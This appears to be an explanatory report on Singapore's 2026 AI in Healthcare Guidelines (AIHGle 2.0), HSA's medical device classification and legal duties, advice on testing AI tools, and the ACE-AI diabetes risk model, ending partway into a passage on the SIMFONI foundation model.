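# Singapore's 2026 guidelines for AI in healthcare and its policy on AI-developed drugs

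## What Singapore announced in March 2026 and who regulates healthcare there

On 10 March 2026 Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, launched the national Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Guidelines, version 2.0 (AIHGle 2.0, pronounced "agile"), which replace a version from 2021. They contain recommendations for the developers who build or maintain AI tools, the healthcare organisations that deploy them, and the doctors, nurses and other professionals who work with them. In the same speech, Ong announced that Singapore would set up regulatory sandboxes, which lift some legal requirements for a defined group of products so that regulators can learn from real use. He also announced that the Health Sciences Authority (HSA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, would accept applications for AI-developed drugs, meaning drugs for which AI did a substantial part of the discovery,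 design or testing.

Mr Ong spoke at the opening of the 29th session of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that tries to align its members' rules on medical devices. HSA, which currently chairs the forum, organised the session, which ran from 9 to 13 March in Singapore and drew more than 400 people (HSA, 2026). Most of the speech was about HSA and how it could help grow Singapore's biomedical industry. The announcements on AI fill seven of the 47 numbered paragraphs in the published text, *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health* (Ong, 2026).

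The three announcements are easy to confuse. The revised guidelines contain no policy on drugs, although *Singapore revises healthcare AI guidelines, attains WHO top rating* (Teo, 2026), a *Straits Times* report, opens by crediting them with getting new drugs to patients faster. The Ministry of Health (MOH) and HSA published the guidelines as a finished document on the day of the speech.

Ong described the sandboxes in general as future plans, without saying how many there would be, when they would start or what they would cover. His one example was an existing arrangement that let public healthcare institutions use lower-risk AI devices in-house without the usual licences and registration.

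The announcement on AI-developed drugs consists of two paragraphs of the speech. Ong said that HSA would be "technology-neutral", holding these drugs to the same standard as any others, and that it had not yet received an application for one. HSA's release that day covers the guidelines but does not mention AI-developed drugs. In March 2026 Singapore had a text for the guidelines, one worked example for the sandboxes, and a statement of intent for the drugs.

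### The ministry, the regulator and the public hospitals

MOH sets health policy and licenses the organisations that provide care. HSA is a statutory board under MOH, meaning a public body with its own founding statute and chief executive, and it decides which drugs and devices may enter the Singapore market. Its chief executive, Raymond Chua, is also MOH's deputy director-general of health for regulation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, HSA authorised vaccines through a special route before the full data were available, and Ong recalled that it had to "exercise judgement and take some risk".

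Ong said public institutions under MOH deliver most of Singapore's healthcare. Three public healthcare clusters, SingHealth, NHG Health and the National University Health System, run the public hospitals and the polyclinics (large public clinics for primary care). Synapxe, the national health technology company, builds and runs their IT. In some projects it develops AI tools, and in others it connects other developers' tools to hospital records. The MOH Office for Healthcare Transformation, a smaller unit, designs and pilots new ways of delivering care. Neither Synapxe nor the Office approves products.

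Under this arrangement, MOH writes guidance for healthcare organisations and licenses them. It also oversees the clusters, which both build and buy AI tools. This makes it easier to coordinate and to run a sandbox for public hospitals. The drawback is that a public hospital that mishandles an AI tool answers to the same minister as the authority that judges it.

### One statute for products, another for providers

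Most of the relevant law is in two statutes, neither of which is about AI. The *Health Products Act 2007*, as published on Singapore Statutes Online, covers health products, including medical devices and most drugs. HSA administers and enforces it. The Act's two most relevant rules prohibit manufacturing a health product without a manufacturer's licence and supplying one that HSA has not registered. Breaking either rule carries a fine of up to S$50,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

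The Act defines "supply" and "manufacture" broadly. Supplying a product means transferring possession of it by any means, paid or unpaid, and includes applying it to a person during a diagnosis, treatment or test. Manufacturing a product includes simply making it. On a plain reading, a hospital that writes its own diagnostic software and uses it on its own patients both manufactures and supplies a device, even if it never sells a copy. However, both prohibitions allow exceptions in "such cases as may be prescribed", and the first sandbox depends on such an exception.

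The *Healthcare Services Act 2020*, also on Singapore Statutes Online, regulates healthcare providers. Its stated purpose is to protect patients' safety and welfare and the continuity of their care. The Director-General of Health, a senior MOH official, administers it. The Act defines a healthcare service broadly, as the assessment, diagnosis, treatment, prevention or alleviation of almost any condition of body or mind, along with nursing and some other care. MOH's *Healthcare services regulation and licensing* explains that a provider must hold a licence before offering any service on the Act's list. The Act replaced an older law on private hospitals and clinics because care was moving beyond fixed premises, according to MOH's *About the Healthcare Services Act (HCSA)*. It now covers care over the internet or by telephone. It does not cover services that the Government itself provides, but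 Singapore's public hospitals are state-owned companies and hold licences as private hospitals do.

Three sets of laws apply when a hospital uses a program that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The Health Products Act determines whether a company may put the program on the market. The Healthcare Services Act governs the hospital that runs it. Laws such as the Medical Registration Act govern the radiologist who reads the result, and the Healthcare Services Act expressly leaves these in place. The three sets of laws correspond roughly to the three roles in AIHGle 2.0: developer, deployer (the healthcare organisation) and user (the professional). The match is imperfect because plenty of hospital AI is not a medical device. For example, a program that plans staff rosters does not need to be registered with HSA, whoever built it.

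### Device classes, registration and licences

A medical device is a product or piece of software intended to diagnose, monitor, treat or alleviate a medical condition. HSA sorts devices into four classes by risk. The examples below come from HSA's *Risk classification of medical devices* and from HealthHub, a public health information site.

| Class | Risk | Examples | Registration before supply |
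| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Low | Wheelchairs, tongue depressors, bandages | Exempt |
| B | Low to moderate | Hypodermic needles, contact lenses, hearing aids | Required |
| C | Moderate to high | Ventilators, X-ray machines, hip implants | Required |
| D | High | Heart valves, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators | Required |

HSA's *Regulatory overview of medical devices* sets out two requirements. A company needs a dealer's licence to make, import or supply devices, and each device in classes B to D normally needs its own registration as well. Registration is HSA's approval to supply a particular device in Singapore, and the evidence HSA requires depends on the risk class and the evaluation route. After approval, the company must notify HSA before it changes a registered device, report adverse events, and warn users if the device turns out to pose a risk. The requirement to notify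 HSA of changes is a greater burden for software than for a wheelchair, because developers revise software all the time.

HSA's *Quality Management System (QMS) for Medical Devices* requires firms seeking a manufacturer's licence to keep a quality system that conforms to ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers control design, production and complaints. For devices in classes B to D, an accredited body must certify that system, or the firm can submit a certificate from an international audit programme. An established device company will already have such a certificate, but a hospital department that has trained a model on its own scans probably will not.

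An AI program's class in the table depends mainly on what the software is for. HSA's *Guidelines on Risk Classification*, which cover medical apps and software that supports clinical decisions, take into account how serious the patient's condition is. A situation counts as serious when, for instance, an accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, or when prompt treatment could prevent lasting harm. Two programs built on the same technique can therefore fall into different classes. The intended purpose comes from the maker's specifications on the label, in the instructions or in promotional material, so a developer's claims help determine the class. On the day of Ong's speech, HSA also released a trial version of an AI tool that gives companies a preliminary estimate of their device's class.

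### The 2021 guidelines and the arrival of generative AI

MOH, HSA and Integrated Health Information Systems (now Synapxe) wrote the first AIHGle, published in 2021. According to the OECD's policy database, the guidelines aimed to improve clinicians' and the public's trust in AI by recommending how to develop and use it safely, and to point developers to HSA's registration requirements. They dealt mainly with AI medical devices and secondarily with other AI in healthcare. The database entry, last updated in July 2024, lists no evaluation of the guidelines, so there is little to show whether they had changed what hospitals or developers did by then.

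The technology had changed. The rules of that period assumed that each tool did one job, as Singapore General Hospital's *AI in healthcare a game changer for Singapore* explains. Such a tool might estimate a patient's chance of kidney failure or look for COVID-19 in a chest X-ray. A single generative model can both summarise a medical file and suggest a diagnosis.

An open-ended model is hard to place in a system that classifies software by intended purpose. Within one conversation, it can summarize notes, which may be clerical work, and suggest a diagnosis, which is close to the core of what a medical device does. It is also harder to test than the kidney tool, whose predictions a developer can compare with what later happened to the patients, because it has no short list of outputs to check.

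The revision covers more kinds of AI use and, oddly enough, adopts a narrower idea of what AI is. The Singapore Medical Association (2026), the doctors' professional body, notes that the 2021 text defined AI as general-purpose technologies that let machines model, automate, forecast and classify. AIHGle 2.0 concentrates on machine learning and deep learning, the branches in which a system learns patterns from data. (The Association dates the release to 13 March; HSA and Ong both give the 10th.)

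The Ministry of Health's *Emerging regulatory policy issues* lists the main updates as clearer responsibilities for each group, guidance on transparency, and new advice on deployment, including how to assess and reduce risks. According to the page, MOH will keep updating the guidelines, which complement HSA's separate rules for medical software. Most of AIHGle 2.0 is advice with no legal force of its own.

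There is already pressure for another update. Tan (2026), in *Speech by Mr Tan Kiat How, Senior Minister of State*, told a health technology conference in August that the risks change once AI can act rather than just recommend. A professional can check a draft note before anything happens. But with a system that acts, Tan said, someone must first settle what it may do, which decisions stay with people, and how to stop it.

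### HSA's standing abroad

Singapore has about six million people, and few companies would design a drug or device for that market alone. HSA's decisions also matter abroad because other regulators use them, a practice supported by HSA's ratings from the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO grades national regulators by maturity level, with level 4 the highest. In late 2021, a team of 15 international assessors and four WHO officials examined HSA's work on medicines (HSA, 2022). WHO's *Singapore medicines regulator world's first to achieve highest maturity level* (2022) reports that the method uses more than 260 indicators, on matters such as product authorisation, testing and the detection of adverse events, and that Singapore was the first of 28 formally assessed countries to reach level 4. Other countries have since reached it. In October 2023, WHO designated HSA a WHO-Listed Authority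 for medicines, a regulator that others can rely on (HSA, 2023).

The rating for devices is new. WHO (2026) announced on 11 March, a day after Ong did, that Singapore was the first member state to reach level 4 for medical devices. Slides by a WHO team lead, Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*, show that the formal assessment took place on 9–13 February 2026. The only other countries they list under the same device programme are Senegal and Bhutan, which had assessed themselves with WHO's help. HSA met a demanding standard, but hardly any other regulators had yet been assessed, so the result does not place it above, say, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In July WHO (2026) published a transitional list of 12 device authorities that others may rely on, which includes HSA, the FDA and the authorities of China, Russia, Japan and the European network. WHO compiled that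 list from earlier recognition and from membership of the forum's management committee. The maturity rating also covers HSA's system for devices as a whole and does not measure how well HSA judges AI.

Ong named nine jurisdictions that refer to HSA's approvals to speed up their own reviews of drugs or devices. Five are in Asia (Malaysia, Thailand, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Sri Lanka), and the others are the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Australia and South Africa. HSA draws on the work of regulators in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan. It also shares the work of reviewing new drugs with Australia, Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom through the Access Consortium.

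In a six-month pilot, Malaysia's regulator approved at least 15 devices that HSA had already registered, according to HSA's release of 12 March (HSA, 2026). The scheme became permanent on 1 March and works in both directions. Malaysia's Medical Device Authority treats an HSA approval as grounds for a "verification" review, which is shorter than the full one (*Approval Issued by Health Science Authority (HSA) Permitted by MDA*). Uzbekistan already accepts HSA's approvals of medicines because of the 2022 rating, and is exploring with Singapore whether to do the same for devices.

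Reliance of this kind shortens a foreign review but seldom replaces it. WHO notes alongside its July list that users of the list decide for themselves whether to rely on another authority. Reliance also requires an existing approval. If HSA registers an AI-developed drug or AI medical software, a company can cite that decision to regulators in Malaysia or the UK. A tool that a Singapore hospital runs in-house under a sandbox exemption has no registration for a foreign regulator to consult.

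## Which AI tools the guidelines cover and what is legally binding

AIHGle 2.0 sorts AI tools by use into Clinical, Clinical-Ops and Ops tools, and covers only the first two. A Clinical tool supports decisions about a patient's diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, and so directly affects care. A Clinical-Ops tool is part of a clinical workflow but doesn't directly affect those decisions. An Ops tool runs general operations, such as staff rostering.

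The law firm Baker McKenzie gives examples from the guidelines. Clinical tools include software that marks suspicious areas on a chest X-ray for a doctor looking for cancer, and software that helps pharmacists sort patients by risk and decide how much pharmaceutical care each needs. Clinical-Ops tools include programs that turn a recorded consultation into draft case notes, and programs that give patients standardised education about their medicines.

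A developer must then check whether the tool is a medical device. The use category determines whether AIHGle 2.0 applies, while device status determines whether the Health Products Act does. HSA's *Digital Health* uses the usual test for software and apps: whether they have a medical purpose. The two tests overlap considerably, but a Clinical tool is not automatically a device.

### Where software becomes a medical device

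The guidelines use pairs of similar tools to show what counts as a medical device. For example, software that transcribes a consultation and drafts a note for the doctor to check is not a device, but it becomes one if it also suggests a diagnosis. Both versions may use the same model, so an update from the vendor can turn an unregistered product into one that may need registration.

This distinction is harder to apply to case notes, which usually contain a diagnosis. Software that writes down a diagnosis the doctor has said aloud, such as gout, is transcribing, but software that fills in a diagnosis the doctor hasn't stated is suggesting one, whatever the vendor calls the feature.

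How much regulation follows depends on the risk class. HSA's *Guidelines on Risk Classification of Standalone Medical Mobile Applications* (2022) put decision-support software in Class A, which is exempt from registration, if it meets four conditions:

- It analyses medical information, such as a patient's history or a set of clinical guidelines.
- It does not acquire, process or analyse an image, signal or pattern from a device or laboratory test.
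- It only supports healthcare professionals in making decisions.
- It does not replace their judgement, and they can independently review the basis for its recommendation.

The last condition is hard for machine learning software to meet, because a doctor often cannot check how a model reached its answer. Software that fails any of the conditions is assigned a class from a grid, based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the software's output.

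| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | C | C | B |
| Serious | C | B | A |
| Non-serious | B | A (B in some cases) | A |

Output drives care if it aids diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency or predicts the risk of a disease. It informs care if it only sets out options or gathers information. The exception in the bottom row concerns software that images, measures or monitors the body. HSA clarified this exception in July 2025. Software is Class B if it analyses a vital process such as heart rate, or images of anatomy such as bone X-rays, to drive care (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

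A transcriber that suggests diagnoses could therefore be Class A if the doctor can see and check its reasons. If not, it could be Class B or C, depending on the illnesses involved. The requirements for a transcriber that becomes a device therefore range from no registration to a fairly demanding review.

The software's class also depends on how its intended purpose is worded. In HSA's examples, software that analyses eye images "to diagnose" diabetic retinopathy is Class C, while software that analyses images of skin lesions "to aid in" telling malignant from benign ones is Class B. HSA treats both conditions as serious, so the difference in class comes from the claimed role of the output.

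### Two risk scores on opposite sides of the line

The guidelines' other pair of examples is harder to follow. MOH and HSA list a score for a patient's risk of falling as not a medical device, but a score for the risks of surgery as one.

This distinction is defensible because a fall is an accident, not a disease, and nurses can respond to a high fall-risk score with simple precautions, such as watching the patient more closely. But a surgical risk score can change whether the patient has the operation, which is clearly a decision about treatment.

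However, HSA's 2022 classification guide suggests that software that predicts falls may be a medical device. In the guide, HSA counts software that predicts migraine risk from diet, sleep, stress and medication as a device, though only Class A. The guide adds that non-device software typically does not analyse information about a specific patient, which a fall-risk score has to do.

A later change may explain part of the difference. HSA's *Update for Guidelines on Risk Classification of SaMD* (2025) added another ground for treating decision-support software as a non-device, namely that its output rests solely on established clinical guidelines. A program that adds up the points on a published fall-risk scale would probably qualify if clinical guidelines recommend that scale, but a model that learned to predict falls from past patients' records probably would not. AIHGle 2.0 focuses mainly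 on learned models.

The same change seems to release some tools that HSA used to place in Class A, such as software that follows accepted guidelines to recommend diabetes treatment based on a blood-sugar test. Class A devices were already exempt from registration, so the practical benefit to the makers of these tools is modest.

The line is clear for software that reads scans and software that sends bills, but unclear for risk scores. A hospital with a tool that predicts which patients will need readmission cannot classify it by comparing it with the two listed scores, because they support opposite answers. For a learned risk score, asking HSA is safer than reasoning from the examples. HSA offers developers a consultation scheme, and digital health products account for over 40% of its consultations.

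### Applications for the public

AIHGle 2.0 also deals with direct-to-consumer applications, which people use without a healthcare professional to interpret the output. An application that is a medical device must meet HSA's requirements, including registration unless it is Class A. For other applications, MOH and HSA recommend that developers avoid output that takes clinical expertise to interpret. A disclaimer does not make such output acceptable.

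HSA's 2022 examples show which software must be registered. An app that analyses users' photographs of their moles and flags moles that could indicate a higher risk of melanoma is a Class B medical device. A chat program that asks about symptoms and refers the user to a professional is not a medical device, and neither is an app that tracks diet or exercise. Since 2018, HSA has had a registration route for software that builds on approvals by regulators in Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan and the United States. Qualifying software can enter the market as soon as the company submits its application, and HSA checks the qualifying criteria afterwards.

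The advice on disclaimers closes a loophole. A product's intended purpose depends largely on how its maker describes it, so developers have an incentive to produce what looks like a diagnosis and add that it is not medical advice. Even under device law, the disclaimer may not exempt the product, because HSA also considers how it is designed and presented.

A recent Singapore product shows how this might apply. Healthcare Today's *Singapore expands partnership with Google* (2026) describes an AI Health Coach that NHG Health, a public healthcare cluster, is developing with Google Cloud for its NHG HealthBot. The coach gives residents advice on lifestyle and prevention, and will focus on increasing screening and preventing frailty. It draws on a separate model that forecasts risks such as chronic disease for small population groups, using de-identified health records and data on climate, environment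 and online searches.

Based on the published descriptions, the part of the coach that reminds people to attend a screening or suggests strength exercises appears not to be a medical device, because it gives ordinary wellness advice that anyone can understand. A forecast for a whole neighbourhood is also quite different from a prediction about one patient.

The coach would come closer to the boundary if it told a resident that her answers put her at high risk of frailty, because that would be a prediction about an individual's health, much like the migraine example. A frailty score without an explanation would also conflict with the advice on consumer output, since most people would not know what it meant. Residents' questions raise harder cases, such as when someone types in a blood test result and asks what it means. NHG has to decide whether the coach interprets the figure or refers the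 person to a polyclinic.

NHG is a healthcare organisation with duties as a deployer, but when a company sells a health chatbot directly to the public, there may be no deployer or professional user. Two of the guidelines' three roles would then be unfilled, leaving only the developer to follow the advice.

### Which duties have legal force

At an HSA briefing on 20 May 2026, a participant asked whether developers had to comply with AIHGle 2.0 when they submitted a device before marketing it. According to Baker McKenzie, HSA confirmed that compliance was not an additional or separate requirement, and that the requirements for AI-enabled devices had not changed since the guidelines came out.

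Although AIHGle 2.0 is a set of recommendations, MOH and HSA call human oversight "mandatory" in it. The word shows how strongly they recommend oversight, but a court could not punish a hospital under the guidelines for letting an AI tool act without it. The hospital might still break another rule, for instance if HSA had registered the tool on the basis that a doctor reviews each result.

The table separates the main duties by their source.

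| Duty | Who bears it | Basis | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register a Class B, C or D device before supply | Developer or supplier | Health Products Act | Binding, with criminal penalties |
| Hold a dealer's licence and keep a quality system | Manufacturer | Health Products Act and licence requirements | Binding |
| Report adverse events and notify HSA of changes | Company responsible for the device | Device law | Binding |
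| Hold a licence for each listed healthcare service | Deployer | Healthcare Services Act | Binding |
| Meet professional standards of care | User | Professional law and codes of conduct | Binding through professional discipline |
| Document who is responsible for what | All three roles | AIHGle 2.0 | Advice |
| Keep AI under human oversight | Mainly deployer and user | AIHGle 2.0 | Advice, unless another rule requires it |
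| Avoid consumer output that needs expert interpretation | Developer | AIHGle 2.0 | Advice |

An order exempts certain AI medical software developed by public healthcare entities from two of the binding duties in the table, as described in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *HSA introduces exemption from manufacturer's licensing and product registration requirements*. Licensing requirements can also tighten without a new statute. Since 1 April 2026, HSA has required applicants for device dealers' licences to submit their latest audit reports along with their quality certificates.

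A court or disciplinary tribunal could consider MOH and HSA's non-binding recommendations when deciding whether a hospital or doctor took reasonable care, although it would not have to treat every departure from them as negligence. Baker McKenzie tells clients that it would be "prudent" to review their tools and internal processes against the guidelines. Public hospitals have a further reason to follow them because MOH oversees the public healthcare clusters. Private developers whose products are not medical devices face the least risk if they ignore them.

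### The role of GL-04

For companies that make device software, GL-04, HSA's regulatory guidelines for software medical devices, matters more than AIHGle 2.0. HSA first published GL-04 in April 2020 and most recently revised it in December 2025. An earlier version, *Regulatory Guidelines for Software Medical Devices* (2022), describes its purpose as clarifying the regulatory requirements over a product's whole life cycle.

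GL-04 is also guidance and not a statute. In practice, though, it sets out what HSA expects to see in a registration application, so a developer who leaves out the test data cannot expect to get the product registered.

HSA's *Medical Devices Industry Briefing* (2026) summarises the December revision. An application for a device that uses machine learning must describe the model, its inputs and outputs, and where it fits in the clinical workflow. It must also give the source, size, labelling and curation of the training and test data, and evidence of performance. The risk assessment has to cover problems specific to machine learning, such as model drift, the loss of accuracy as new data become less like the training data. The revision also adds a section on the Change Management Program, a streamlined route for software updates that HSA has approved in advance.

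AIHGle 2.0 covers much of the same material as GL-04, but for a wider group. GL-04 is written for manufacturers of medical devices, so it is little help to a hospital deciding which tool to buy or how to train its staff. It also does not apply to tools that only transcribe. For those tools, AIHGle 2.0 is the main health-specific guidance, although general laws, such as those on personal data, still apply.

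### What changed from the 2021 version

MOH and HSA kept the basic form of the 2021 guidelines but changed the scope and added material, mostly for deployers and about generative AI.

| Point | 2021 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meaning of AI | General-purpose technologies that model, automate, forecast or classify | All AI in principle, with a focus on machine learning and deep learning |
| Main subject | AI medical devices first, other healthcare AI second | Clinical and Clinical-Ops uses, whether or not the tool is a device |
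| Responsibilities | Recommendations for safe development and implementation | Separate responsibilities for developers, deployers and users |
| Generative AI | Predates its spread in healthcare | General considerations on its use |
| Help for deployers | No deployers' toolkit | Deployers' toolkit and infographic |
| Link to device law | Directs developers to HSA's registration requirements | Directs developers to GL-04, with examples of what counts as a device |
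| Legal status | Recommendations | Recommendations |

The most important change is probably in the guidelines' main subject. Note-writing programs were secondary in the 2021 guidelines, as the OECD describes them, but belong to one of the two main categories in the 2026 version. This makes sense now that hospitals use generative AI for paperwork as well as for reading scans.

Some of the other changes appear to improve on topics that the 2021 version already covered. In its May briefing, HSA listed "clearer" accountability, "stronger" transparency and explainability requirements, and "enhanced" tools for validating and monitoring AI. The word "requirements" is a little unfortunate, given what HSA told developers at the same event about the guidelines' legal status.

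AIHGle 2.0 rests on seven ethical principles: safety, fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness, security and data protection, and alignment with human values or goals. Such principles are common in AI policy and are rarely specific enough to guide a hospital's daily work. The guidelines are more useful where they try to assign tasks under each principle to a developer, a deployer or a user.

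### Guidance or legislation

The best argument for guidance is that the technology changes faster than legislation. In August 2026, five months after the launch, Tan was already asking how to control systems that act rather than only recommend. Singapore's regulators can revise guidance quickly. HSA changed its classification guide in July 2025 and GL-04 that December, and HSA's *Guidance documents for medical devices* includes a cybersecurity guide dated August 2026. A statute based on today's idea of human review might soon be too strict for some tools and too loose for others.

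Guidance can also cover tools that existing law barely regulates. To legislate, Parliament would have to define which transcribers and chatbots to regulate, and any definition would create borderline cases, whereas MOH and HSA can give advice on all of them. The approach fits the stated aim, which Teo reports as supporting innovation while ensuring safety and quality. It is also less risky than it would be in a country with no device law, because the software most likely to injure someone through a wrong diagnosis generally needs registration anyway.

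The case against, which starts from the same fact, is that AIHGle 2.0 adds least where device law is already strong and carries no penalties for tools that device law doesn't cover. A transcriber that omits a drug allergy from a case note can hurt a patient even though it never suggests a diagnosis. No regulator has to approve such a tool before it is used, and a vendor that tests it poorly commits no offence merely by failing to follow AIHGle 2.0. Careless hospitals need the advice more than the careful ones that will follow it, but they can ignore it until something goes wrong.

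For clinical genetic testing, MOH went further than guidelines and issued a code of practice in 2018, which sets minimum standards for healthcare institutions and doctors. MOH says it is reviewing the code and will turn it into regulations under the Healthcare Services Act. Parts of AIHGle 2.0 could plausibly follow the same path, but not quickly, since the code is eight years old and the regulations are still to come. MOH has not said that it plans to do the same for AI.

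The guidelines need not all have the same legal status. Advice on how to test generative models will probably need frequent revision, so putting it into law now makes little sense. The recommendation on consumer output is better suited to law because it is short, does not depend on any particular technology, and protects people who have no clinician to catch a mistake. A basic duty to assign a named person to supervise each Clinical tool would also suit legislation. If MOH and HSA regard oversight as mandatory, they could write a minimum requirement into regulations or licence conditions and leave the details to guidance.

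## What developers should do about data, testing and updates

MOH and HSA's advice to developers covers the whole life of a tool, from the first design decisions to the disposal of its data.

### From design to disposal

A developer has to decide early which patients the tool will serve, because that determines which data are representative. Training data are representative if they resemble those patients in age, sex, ethnicity and severity of illness, and come from similar equipment. A diabetes model trained on data from hospital inpatients will have learned mostly from advanced disease and may do poorly in a polyclinic. Even a set of a million records can contain very few Malay women over 80, so the developer needs to check results for each group as well as overall.

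MOH and HSA also want the training and test data to be independent of each other. A model can overfit, which means it learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, and only unfamiliar data will reveal this. HSA lists overfitting among the risks that makers of machine-learning devices must control. Developers can lose this independence by accident if they split a set of X-rays at random, because images of one patient may end up in both sets. The model can then score better on the test by recognising patients from its training data.

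The developers of LEA-Net, a Singapore model that predicts lower-limb amputation, took the usual approach. They used more than 830,000 SingHealth patient records and set aside about 250,000 of them for validation, according to Antara News' *Getting a leg up on diabetic lower limb amputation*. This tests the model on new patients, but only on patients from the same public healthcare cluster. Records from another cluster, with different laboratories and record-keeping habits, would be a harder test.

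The guidelines also limit the use of synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. They can protect privacy and enlarge small patient groups, but they add little new information. If a developer has 40 real patients with a rare disease and generates 4,000 artificial ones, the model still learns about the disease from 40 people. Synthetic data are even less useful for testing, because the generator may have missed the same unusual cases as the model, so the final test should use real patients.

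Developers should compare the tool with the standard of care, meaning what clinicians do now. Finding 85% of fractures is a poor result if radiologists already find 92%. If radiologists will work with the tool, developers should compare radiologists using it with radiologists working without it, since a good program can still distract its users.

The instructions for use should give the results, the intended patients, the inputs the tool needs and the situations where it is unreliable. After release, the developer should keep monitoring performance. This usually requires help from the hospital, which knows what happened to the patients.

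MOH and HSA ask for secure disposal when a tool is retired. Patient data may remain in training sets, backups and logs, and possibly in the model itself, since models can memorise parts of their training data. The developer can't delete everything immediately, because it has to keep enough to investigate late complaints. HSA also expects makers of device software to run it on a supported operating system and to plan for the end of that support, so the operating system's vendor can in effect decide when a tool is retired.

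### What a test score means for a patient

Developers commonly report three measures for a tool that predicts disease:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease, or who will develop it, whom the tool flags.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. (The curve itself plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold.)
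- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who really have the disease or will develop it.

A flagged patient mostly wants to know the third number, which depends heavily on how common the disease is. Antara News reports that LEA-Net has a sensitivity of nearly 80% and a specificity (the share of unaffected people it does not flag) of close to 90%. The table shows the results of using a tool with exactly 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 people in three different populations.

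| Share who will develop the disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (3,000 people) | 2,400 | 700 | 77% |
| 10% (1,000 people) | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% (100 people) | 80 | 990 | 7% |

The same alert is probably correct in the first population but probably wrong in the third. In the third, 9,900 people will stay healthy, and a 10% error rate among them produces 990 false alarms, compared with 80 correct alerts. If a developer tests a tool in a specialist clinic and sells it for general screening, a smaller share of its alerts will be correct, as in the lower rows of the table, even if the software hasn't changed. In practice, sensitivity and specificity often change as well, because early disease is harder to detect.

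A model with a good AUC can also have a poorly chosen threshold. *Machine learning and deep learning predictive models for type 2 diabetes*, a 2021 review, lists a neural network with an AUC of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.96. Its sensitivity was only 0.31, so it missed more than two-thirds of the people who developed diabetes. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk go on to develop the disease. If a developer halved every score from a well-calibrated model, the stated risks would be wrong, but the AUC would stay the same because the ranking wouldn't change.

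Lower sensitivity can be justified. Ong told a technology conference in July that AI can find anomalies so slight that clinicians don't know what to do with them. Public hospitals therefore tune AI to highlight findings with a clear treatment pathway.

### The ACE-AI risk model

Synapxe's Assisted Chronic Disease Explanation using AI (ACE-AI) shows how much of this a Singapore developer makes public. It predicts whether a person will develop diabetes or hyperlipidaemia (high blood levels of fats such as cholesterol) within three years. The Ministry of Health's *Becoming a Healthier Population* (2026) confirms that Healthier SG, the national preventive care scheme, is due to use ACE-AI in its screening programme from early 2027. General practitioners (GPs) and polyclinic doctors will see the risk status of their enrolled patients in their record systems. High-risk patients will get subsidised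 screening for cardiovascular risk every year instead of every three years.

Work on the tool began in 2021, according to Synapxe's *5 things you didn't know about the development of ACE-AI*. Eighteen GPs tried it in a three-month pilot in 2024, and further validation followed in 2025. The GPs found the display clear and said the predictions helped them talk to patients. This is useful evidence about the tool's design, but a three-month pilot can't show whether three-year predictions are correct.

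Synapxe's *Hospitals in Singapore cite AI model capable of predicting diabetic kidney disease* reports that the developers tested the model's accuracy on historical data not used to train it. The training data came to about 3.6 million records, which AIHGle 2.0 describes as derived from patient records from 2015 to 2021. The word "derived" suggests that one patient could account for several records, for example by visiting a clinic over several years. If the outcomes also stop in 2021, the last patients with three full years of follow-up entered the data in 2018, nine years before the rollout.

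The guidelines compare ACE-AI with the Framingham calculator, a natural reference point because doctors already use risk scores of this kind. But the Framingham calculator usually estimates the risk of heart disease over ten years, while ACE-AI estimates the chance of a diagnosis of diabetes or hyperlipidaemia within three. Only a test on the same outcome could show which predicts better. A more informative comparison would be with a simple rule based on age, weight and the latest blood tests, because such a rule could identify a patient whose blood sugar is just below the diabetic range as high-risk without deep learning.

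The only public performance figure comes from the Ministry of Health, which wrote that people flagged as high-risk have more than a 75% chance of a diagnosis within three years. This is a positive predictive value, but The Online Citizen's *Singapore to extend MediShield Life coverage to preventive cancer surgeries* (2026) reported it as an accuracy rate.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 enrolled patients will receive a diagnosis within three years. The tool flags 20 people, and 16 of them are among the 100. Its positive predictive value is therefore 80%, which fits the ministry's statement, but its sensitivity is 16% because it missed the other 84. Its accuracy, the share of all 1,000 patients it classified correctly, is 91%, compared with 90% for a tool that never flags anyone.

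Synapxe's public descriptions of ACE-AI, including *About Assisted Chronic Disease Explanation using AI (ACE-AI)*, give no sensitivity, AUC or calibration, and there appears to be no published study of its accuracy. It is also unclear how much of the 75% comes from each disease. A tool could reach that figure mainly by predicting high cholesterol and still be mediocre at predicting diabetes. By contrast, *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model Using Administrative Health Data* (Ravaut, Harish and colleagues, 2021) reports discrimination and calibration, including calibration across subgroups, for a diabetes model covering 2.1 million residents of Ontario, Canada.

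MOH should publicly explain its choice of threshold. An alert leads only to more frequent screening, which is fairly cheap and carries little risk. A person with a 60% chance of a diagnosis would seem to need that too, but would stay on the three-year schedule. Clinic capacity or the cost of subsidies may justify the choice, but MOH has not said so.

Synapxe says ACE-AI's development strictly followed the updated guidelines. Most of the work came before March 2026, however, so it is doubtful that the guidelines shaped it. Synapxe also helped write AIHGle 2.0, so its work on ACE-AI probably partly influenced the guidelines.

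### SIMFONI and the debate on consent

The Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model (SIMFONI) is a much broader project. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Consortium for Clinical Research and Innovation, Singapore (CRIS), part of what Ong calls the MOH family, set up the programme in 2025, and Ong announced it on 9 July 2026. Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026) reports that the consortium started it because most healthcare foundation models were trained on data from Western populations and may be less accurate in Singapore, a concern Ong also raised.

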